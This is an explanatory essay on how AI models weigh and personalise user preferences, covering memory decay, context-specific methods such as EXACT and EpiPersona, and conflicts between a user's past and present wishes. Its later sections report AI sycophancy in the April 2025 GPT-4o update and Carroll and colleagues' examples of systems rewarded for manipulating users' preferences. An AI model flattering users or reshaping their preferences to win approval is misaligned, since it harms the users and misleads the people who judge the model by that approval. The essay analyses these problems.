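An assistant that keeps old memories has to decide how much they count. One simple rule halves a signal's weight at regular intervals. If a signal is $a$ days old and the half-life is $h$ days, its weight is

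$$w = 2^{-a/h}$$

Suppose a user asked for short answers six times, 60 days ago, and for long answers twice, 5 days ago. The result depends on the half-life:

| Half-life | Six signals for short answers | Two signals for long answers | Preferred length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6 × 0.25 = 1.50 | 2 × 0.89 = 1.78 | Long |
| 60 days | 6 × 0.50 = 3.00 | 2 × 0.94 = 1.89 | Short |

The inferred preference flips at a half-life of about 35 days. Whether the right half-life is shorter or longer than that depends on how quickly this user's preferences change, which the eight signals alone cannot show. A developer could choose the half-life that best predicts users' later choices, but that would be an average over people whose preferences change at different speeds.

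A short half-life helps the model adapt when preferences change, but it also makes the model more sensitive to noise, because each decision relies on fewer signals. If a user gives one signal a week, a 60-day half-life averages out random errors about as well as 25 equally weighted signals would, and a 30-day half-life about as well as 12.

Time alone never changes which preference wins, since every weight shrinks by the same factor. If the user says nothing more for another 60 days, a half-life of 30 days leaves a weight of 0.38 for short answers and 0.45 for long ones. Long answers still win, but the total weight is now less than that of one fresh signal. An assistant that also considered the total could treat this as a reason to ask the user which they prefer.

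Some preferences should not decay with age. With a half-life of 30 days, a peanut allergy mentioned once, a year ago, has a weight of about 0.0002. Using a single half-life for all memories is therefore dangerous, and decay makes more sense for news topics or answer length than for medical constraints.

Existing systems apply decay in different ways. *Choosing How to Remember* (2026) describes MemoryOS, which has short-, mid- and long-term layers and lets memories decay. Mem0 raises the rank of recently accessed memories and gradually lowers the others, without deleting any. But a recently accessed memory is not necessarily one the user recently confirmed. If the assistant keeps retrieving an outdated preference, it could stay near the top even if the user has not repeated it for months. A food allergy, which matters only when the user asks about food, could drop in rank.

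### Separating the contexts first

Now suppose that the six requests for short answers came from work and the two for long answers from home. With the shorter half-life, the assistant gives long answers everywhere, which is wrong at work, and with the longer one it gives short answers everywhere, which is wrong at home. Both errors occur because time weighting treats a difference between places as a change over time. If the assistant keeps the two sets of requests apart, either half-life gives the right result in both places, because all the work requests favour short answers and all the home requests favour long ones.

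Keeping a separate preference for each context helps only if the assistant can recognise the context. Suppose a user wants short answers only for work questions, which make up three-quarters of what they ask. An assistant that always gives short answers is right 75% of the time. An assistant that keeps the preferences separate is right as often as it identifies the context correctly, so it must do that more than 75% of the time to do better.

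Splitting the evidence by context also leaves less for each one. On the user's first evening at home, the assistant has no signals from there, so its best guess is the office preference. It can start with that preference and let a couple of requests at home override it there, without deleting the office memory. Similarly, a new user's own choices can override the majority's preference.

Like Kim and colleagues, Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, reject the assumption that preferences are the same everywhere. They infer the context from the subject of the request. Their method, EXACT, needs a user's past choices between pairs of answers and a list of 42 attributes, such as "concise", "formal" and "empathetic". For each past prompt $x$, it looks for the set of three attributes, $A$, that best explains the choice:

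$$\max_A \; \big[\log \pi(y_w \mid x, A) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x, A)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the language model gives to an answer when the prompt includes those attributes, $y_w$ is the answer the user chose, and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. Trying every set of three attributes would take 11,480 comparisons for each choice. EXACT takes 123 because it adds one attribute at a time, keeping the best so far.

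When a new request arrives, EXACT finds the most similar past prompt and adds that prompt's three attributes to the request. A question about a contract might retrieve "formal, concise, analytic", while one about a quarrel with a friend might retrieve warmer attributes. The model needs no further training.

Yu and colleagues support this with a theorem about averages. In simplified form, suppose that the right value in context $j$ is $\mu_j$, the average over all contexts is $\bar\mu$, and each signal has random error with variance $\sigma^2$. With $m$ signals in total and $n_j$ in this context, the expected squared errors are

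$$\text{pooled: } (\bar\mu - \mu_j)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m} \qquad\qquad \text{separate: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n_j}$$

More data reduces the part of the pooled error that comes from noise, but not the part that comes from mixing contexts. Suppose a user wants short answers at the office, coded as 0, and long ones at home, coded as 1, and each signal has a noise variance of 0.16. Pooling six office signals with two home signals gives an average of 0.25 and an expected squared error at home of 0.58. Using only the two home signals reduces that error to 0.08. But if the user wanted the same length everywhere, pooling would give an error of only 0.02, a quarter of the error from using the home signals alone. The full theorem also assumes that the contexts differ by much more than the noise, and it concerns the subjects of prompts, so it helps only if preferences vary by subject.

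The researchers tested EXACT on two collections of human choices. In PRISM, people compared answers from language models, and in the other they compared summaries of Reddit posts. The task was to predict which of two answers a user had preferred. These are averages over three small models:

| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| User's past choices placed in the prompt | 57.1% | 58.4% |
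| Drift: one set of attribute weights per user | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Separate reward model for each user | 54.4% | 56.4% |
| EXACT | 66.3% | 63.8% |

EXACT scored highest in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, and was half a point behind the best method in the sixth. For the Reddit posts, a judge model chose EXACT's answers over the unpersonalised model's 72% to 78% of the time.

The lead may come partly from how the researchers divided the data. They split each user's choices at random into training and test sets, and both collections can contain several choices about the same prompt, so the "most similar past prompt" may be the test prompt itself. In one user's record, ten test cases matched only two of the eight distinct past prompts, one six times and the other four, as would happen if prompts were repeated. A new request from a real user would seldom have such a close match.

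The PRISM test was also small. Each sample had ten users with about 20 choices each, which left about 40 test cases. With so few cases, chance alone should make the accuracy vary by about 7 points between samples, but the paper reports a surprisingly small variation of 1 point or less over three samples.

Yu and colleagues give examples of users whose choices seem to contradict one another. One user preferred numbered steps for cooking lasagne but advice in flowing prose for last-minute revision. The rejected lasagne answer said only that there were many great recipes and the choice depended on personal preference, so the user may have rejected it because it was useless. Noise could also explain the contradiction, since people contradict themselves even when they judge the same pair of answers twice.

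EXACT is poorly protected against mistaken choices because it bases each answer on a single past prompt. If the user chose the wrong answer to that prompt, the attributes describe an answer they didn't want. When a user has judged the same prompt several times, EXACT keeps only the attributes that best explain one of the choices, although counting the choices would protect better against mistakes. It also ignores dates, so a three-year-old choice about a similar subject can outweigh last week's choice about a slightly less similar one. Retrieving several similar prompts and giving newer ones more weight would reduce both problems.

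### Reward models that take account of the user

The separate reward model for each user did worst in Yu and colleagues' comparison, probably because some 16 choices are too few to train on. Other methods train one reward model on everyone's choices and give it a description of the user, $z_u$, as a further input. The Bradley–Terry formula becomes

$$P(A \succ B \mid u) = \sigma\big(r(A, z_u) - r(B, z_u)\big)$$

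This deals with conflicts between users. A user who dislikes headings has a different $z_u$ from the majority, so the model no longer has to treat that user's choices as mistakes.

Conflicts within one person's preferences are harder to resolve. LoRe, a method from 2025, describes each user as a weighted mixture of a few shared reward functions. If one function rewards brevity and another rewards detail, a user who has shown both preferences gets a weight of about half on each, and the model rates short and long answers equally. Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the user's past choices to infer a probability distribution over possible descriptions of that user. A wide distribution can represent uncertainty about a user whose choices are few or contradictory.

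Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EpiPersona*, object that existing methods mix a user's stable tendencies with whatever was particular to past conversations. Their model, EpiPersona, represents each user by several profiles. A language model first turns the user's past choices into lists of numbers that represent the likely reasons for them. EpiPersona then replaces each list with the nearest entry in a codebook that all users share:

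$$m^* = \arg\min_m \lVert w - z^{(m)} \rVert$$

Here $w$ is the list for one batch of choices and $z^{(m)}$ is its $m$-th entry. Someone who wants quick answers about work and someone who wants quick answers about shopping could share an entry. The user with two preferences could have one entry for efficiency and another for thorough explanation. The model then combines the user's entries with the current request to score an answer or write a description of what the user wants in this case.

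Replacing each list with a shared entry removes details specific to a single choice, including some random errors. It can also remove unusual tastes, because the entries come from everyone's data and a rare preference may have no entry close to it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the scoring version on users and conversations not in the training data. Besides PRISM, they used Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models. MRM, one of the rival methods, trains a reward model to adapt quickly to each new user.

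| Method | PRISM, 3B model | PRISM, 8B model | Arena, 3B model | Arena, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 56.6% | 57.1% | 51.9% | 54.1% |
| LoRe | 53.6% | 51.7% | 53.2% | 52.5% |
| MRM | 55.7% | 57.1% | 56.8% | 56.7% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 58.2% | 56.7% | 54.9% |
| EpiPersona | 60.2% | 58.5% | 59.6% | 57.5% |

EpiPersona scored highest in all four tests, but by small margins. With the larger model on PRISM, it beat VPL by 0.3 points, where the margin of error is about 1.8 points. On Arena, the margin of error is more than 5 points. LoRe did worse than no personalisation in three of the four tests. The accuracies on PRISM are also lower than EXACT's, perhaps partly because of the stricter separation of past and test conversations.

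The version that writes descriptions gives better evidence for the codebook. With those descriptions, a judge model predicted users' choices correctly 59.4% of the time on PRISM and 66.1% on Arena, compared with 57.6% and 62.7% without the codebook.

EpiPersona had its clearest advantage on requests that had little in common with the user's earlier ones. Its accuracy was 4.3 points lower on these than on familiar requests, while the accuracy of two methods that describe the user in words fell by 17.8 and 14.4 points. EXACT would have no similar prompt to retrieve for such requests, but nobody has compared it directly with EpiPersona.

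EpiPersona does not discount old choices. Suppose a user wanted long answers until the spring and has wanted short ones since. Both profiles stay in the record, and the model can explain the difference only by the subjects of the requests. If the user was planning a wedding before the spring and looking for a flat afterwards, the model may learn that they like long answers about weddings. Time weighting led to the opposite error with the office and home signals, where it treated a difference in context as a change. Adding the date of each choice to the input could help the model tell the two apart, if enough users in the training data had changed their minds.

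## Which preference should count when a person is of two minds

In September, a student asks an AI tutor never to give her solutions, even if she begs. In December, the night before an assignment is due, she is stuck on the last problem and begs for the solution. The tutor has a record of both requests, and both are sincere.

The tutor needs a standard for deciding which of her wishes should count, because better measurement would not settle this conflict. She means her December request, and her September rule is still current, since she may well want it back tomorrow. Separating the contexts doesn't help, because she made the rule for exactly this kind of night. If the tutor asks what she wants, she will give one answer tonight and another on Saturday.

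### Four standards for one night

The simplest standard is to follow the latest request. The student will live with the result, and she knows things in December that she didn't know in September, for instance that she has been ill for a week or will lose a scholarship if she fails. A tutor that won't let her cancel her own instruction is no longer under her control. But if the latest request always wins, the September rule was useless, because its only purpose was to apply on a night like this.

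Following her considered wish would give the rule some force. She made the rule calmly and with deadlines in mind, so a refusal would enforce only her own values. But a calm decision can still be badly informed. She may have been picturing an ordinary bad evening, not a week of flu, and the tutor would have to guess whether she meant the rule to cover both.

The tutor could instead do whatever the student will later be glad it did. By January she will know her mark and how the exam went, which she could not know when she made either request. But the tutor has to act now, and what it does will influence what she is later glad about. She may be grateful if it gives her the solution and she passes, but also if it refuses and she works out the answer at two in the morning, so either choice could meet this standard.

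A fourth standard is her welfare, whatever she says. People sometimes want things that harm them, and some still want them afterwards, so asking them what they want would not reveal the harm. But someone then has to decide whether the mark, the understanding or a night's sleep is best for her. This standard is the most open to the charge of paternalism, or overriding people's choices for their own good. Refusing her because a developer believes learning matters more than marks has no basis in her own words, unlike refusing her because of her September request.

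### When people use more and benefit less

Developers often avoid this choice by measuring what people do and treating it as what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away.

Their model describes someone scrolling through posts or videos. The user has an impulsive side, which reacts only to the current item, and a reflective side, which thinks ahead. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, which happens with probability $p$, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective side decides. After each item, the reflective side still has an interest in seeing more with probability $q$. While that interest lasts, an item is worth $v$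 on average, and the time it takes would be worth $W$ elsewhere. The expected benefit and length of a session are

$$\text{benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \text{length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

In each formula, the first term covers the items the user wanted to see, and the second covers those they saw because they couldn't stop. If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective side never opens the app. With $W = 1$ and $v = 1.5$, the formulas give these results:

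| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.87 | 0 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| Harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Harder still | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Slightly harder again | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A user may be much better off after a session of 7.5 items or may have wasted their time, and session length alone can't show which. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only $p$, the value that maximises session length leaves the user with no benefit. Raising $p$ any further makes the user quit abruptly, which would puzzle a company that had seen session length rise until then.

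Some pull can still be good for the user, for example when content that is harder to stop is also more valuable. If $v = 1.5 + 0.8p$, the benefit peaks at 3.5 when $p$ is 0.5, but session length keeps growing until $p$ is about 0.86, where the benefit is again zero. This can happen without a greedy company, since the platform in the model wants its users to be well off but mistakenly treats use as a measure of benefit.

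Kleinberg and colleagues, however, assume an answer to the tutor's question. They treat the reflective side's preferences as the person's actual ones, which is the considered-wish standard. They also take as given which side is which, but the tutor may not be able to tell. The student's later request, in December, could come from panic, or she may have thought hard about her scholarship and concluded that the rule is no longer worth keeping.

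An experiment in *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the two standards favour different answers. In the experiment, 198 people chose between pairs of answers to personal questions, one from an ordinary model and the other from a version trained to leave more of the judgement to the user. People who picked the answer they preferred chose the trained version's answer 46% of the time, while those told to choose as if they wanted to reason about the situation themselves chose it 53% of the time. The gap is small, and the significance tests treat each person's ten choices as independent, so the 53% is hard to distinguish from an even split. Because the instruction supplied the wish to reason, the result shows that people can recognise which answer suits that wish, but not how many of them have it.

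### Preferences that form when someone asks

So far, the tutor has had to choose between two preferences the student already has. But she may have no settled view on how much learning she would give up for a better mark, and form one only when somebody asks. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often form preferences this way, especially when decisions are complex or unfamiliar.

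Some of that evidence comes from gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, who considered two bets. The first offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when the same people named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the second. Of those who had chosen the first bet, 87% still asked more for the second. People seem to focus on the amounts of money when they set a price and on the chance of winning when they choose.

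The same thing happens outside gambling. In another study that Slovic reviews, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that saved each life more cheaply. Other groups saw the two programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make them equally attractive. Only 4% of those answers implied a preference for saving more lives. Unlike random error in ratings, these shifts depend on how the question is asked.

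Adding a third option can also change which of two others people prefer, according to findings reviewed in *Context-Dependent Preferences* (Tversky and Simonson, 1993). Most people offered a good toaster for $20 and a somewhat better one for $30 take the cheaper one, but many switch to the $30 toaster when a marginally better one for $50 is added. Their model explains such shifts by giving each option a value that depends partly on how it compares with the others on offer. A tutor that offers a student "a hint or the full solution" might therefore get a different answer if it also offers to solve a similar problem.

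Researchers disagree about how general these effects are. In one of them, a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) argues that this may happen only when numbers describe every feature of a product, and *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* lists several failed attempts to replicate it. The reversals between choosing and pricing are more robust. Economists who tried to discredit them reproduced them, although two later studies eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Preferences that people have acted on many times are probably more stable than those they form on the spot.

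If the student's preference forms during the conversation, the tutor can't discover it without influencing it. Asked "Do you want to learn this or just get the answer?", she may choose learning because it is the nobler answer. Asked "How many marks would you give up to solve it yourself?", she might say "none". Slovic quotes advice that survey designers should work as architects of a person's values, not as archaeologists uncovering what is already there.

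The other part of Cheng and colleagues' research may illustrate the problem. They analysed the past chats of 52 people and showed each person how often they had left personal judgements to AI. Many were surprised and dissatisfied, and resolved to do it less. But the study's tool labelled this use "Tell me what to think or do" and the alternative "Help me work it out myself". The first label is unflattering, so the wording may have caused some of the dissatisfaction.

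### Scoring well by changing what the user wants

Training can reward an assistant for influencing a user's preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a case much like the tutor's. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, and later she asks it to order fast food. If the assistant was trained to satisfy her, it may have learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

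To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues let the person's way of judging things change over time. In simplified form, a system's total score is

$$U = \sum_t R_{\theta}(a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the system's action at step $t$, and $R_\theta$ is the score the person gives that action in state of mind $\theta$, which includes their preferences, beliefs and moods. Ordinary training treats $\theta$ as fixed. If $\theta$ can change, the developer has to decide which version of the person scores the action.

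In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he hates this and scores it −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores it +100. If Bob scores each step as he feels at the time, three steps total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system gets the most reward by converting him. If the original Bob scores every step, the system doesn't show him the theories. But if Bob was already a believer when training began, scoring by his original view rewards the system for keeping him one, even if he later has doubts.

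Planning less far ahead only partly solves the problem. A system that considers one step at a time won't accept an initial loss to convert Bob, but it will show him clickbait, which raises his score now and makes him distrust the system later. Carroll and colleagues prove for a simple class of cases that a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to change the user if the changed user would give higher average scores than the original user ever could.

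They compare eight objectives, and each has a cost:

| Objective | Who scores the system's actions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to please |
| Final | The user at the end, looking back | Ignores all earlier objections to being changed |
| Initial | The user at the start | Can lock in early preferences and make the later user miserable |
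| Natural shifts | The user as they would have become without the system | No credit for helping the user develop further; unwanted influence is still possible |
| Constrained real-time | The user at each moment, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| Myopic | The user now, ignoring later effects | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
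| Privileged | One version of the user that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the user could become, each of whom must be at least as well off as without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The tutor's four standards roughly match the real-time, initial, final and privileged objectives. Under the real-time objective, the tutor could raise its score by persuading the student in October that struggling with problems is pointless, because every solution would then please her. Under the last objective in the table, the tutor could not do what she begs for, or what she asked for in September, if doing so would leave some version of her worse off.

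These toy examples use invented scores, so they show that such incentives can exist but not how often real systems act on them. The examples also assume that the developer knows exactly what each version of the user wants. Carroll and colleagues think this assumption strengthens their conclusion, since the problem remains even with perfect information. They are not entirely pessimistic, because people without any theory of which wishes count still manage to help friends who change their minds.

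### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Giving more weight to immediate approval in training can make a model more sycophantic. This happened noticeably with ChatGPT after an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model reached all users on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering people, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

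The update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that it can favour agreeable answers. The company believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that memory of the user sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

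Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and none of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' approval and later said this was the wrong decision. It has since said that problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch even when user trials look good.

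A thumbs-up records what someone thinks just after reading an answer. The student would probably give one for the solution at eleven at night, and nobody would ask her again after the exam. In an earlier statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI similarly said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. But OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures for the effect of each, so it's unclear how much the thumbs data contributed. The episode also doesn't show that ChatGPT changed what its users wanted, as happens in Carroll and colleagues' examples. It may only have given them more of what they already liked.

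### What five days of advice changed

Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you*, published in September 2026, looked for changes in users themselves. In the study, 992 people talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had a memory of earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a long survey, and a control group's had no information about the user.

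Most of the changes came with repeated use and were about the same in all three groups. Day by day, people felt closer to the chatbot, found it more competent and useful, considered their conversations more intimate, and became more willing to take its advice. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points a day, while the three groups' averages were all between 4.1 and 4.3. Personalisation made no clear difference to closeness, regret about sharing information, or how creepy people found the chatbot.

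Personalisation did affect how people took advice and shared information. After the first day, both personalised groups were less willing to take advice than the control group, by 0.34 points with memory and 0.39 with the survey profile. The survey group's gap shrank by about half by the fifth day. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day, so remembered information can't explain that group's initial gap. The researchers suggest that the extra instructions on how to personalise may explain it.

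People whose chatbot had memory also revealed personal details at a faster-growing rate, although they didn't rate their conversations as more intimate than the other groups did. In a separate task, they accepted more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions than the control group did, but no more of its impossible ones. These results were exploratory and not corrected for the number of tests. The survey group ended the study more comfortable asking human experts for advice than the control group did, a difference that remained significant after correction.

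The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't separate the effects of repeated use from those of thinking about relationships and filling in the same questionnaires for five days. It lasted less than a week, and the researchers chose the topics.

Even so, one result bears directly on the tutor. After the study, participants found it more acceptable for people to seek friendship and care from chatbots and to share intimate information with them. Acceptance of sharing intimate information rose the most, by 0.74 points. If using a chatbot makes people more accepting of chatbots, their later approval is a biased test of whether the chatbot served them well.

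### Rules that users set for themselves

Developers could let users choose the standard. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, propose that companies offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for long-term well-being. Users would choose between a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them and a coach that challenges them. Anderson and colleagues respond to the charge of paternalism by arguing that the user picks the role, the assistant must briefly justify any pushback, and the user can overrule it. They admit that defaults and labels would still steer people.

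The right to overrule answers the charge well, but it means the latest request always prevails. If the student can switch off the coach at eleven at night, the rule she set in September is only a reminder. That may be enough on some nights, because being reminded of her own reasons could persuade her to try a hint first. A flat refusal would be firmer, but she could get around it by opening another chatbot.

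Anyone testing such a mode must also choose which preference counts. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) introduces GoalPref-Bench, in which a user's long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference. For example, a user wants to avoid injury over the long term but wants extreme workouts now. Each scenario gives the AI an aim that matches the long-term goal, so a model can score well by always favoring that goal, even when the user has good reason to give it up.

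The tutor could avoid some of the difficulty by asking more questions in September, when the student sets her rule. It could ask what should happen the night before a deadline and how she may cancel the rule. She might choose hints for the first half hour and the full solution after that. Slovic's evidence suggests that these questions would shape her answer. He describes a similar worry about doctors, who help patients form preferences about treatment and should do so consciously, without dominating them. But in September she would at least have time to think and to reject the tutor's suggestions.

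She could also make cancellations take effect only the next morning. That would stop her from dropping the rule in a panic, but the delay would also apply if she had been ill all week. She would need an exception for illness, and the tutor would have to take her word that she was ill.
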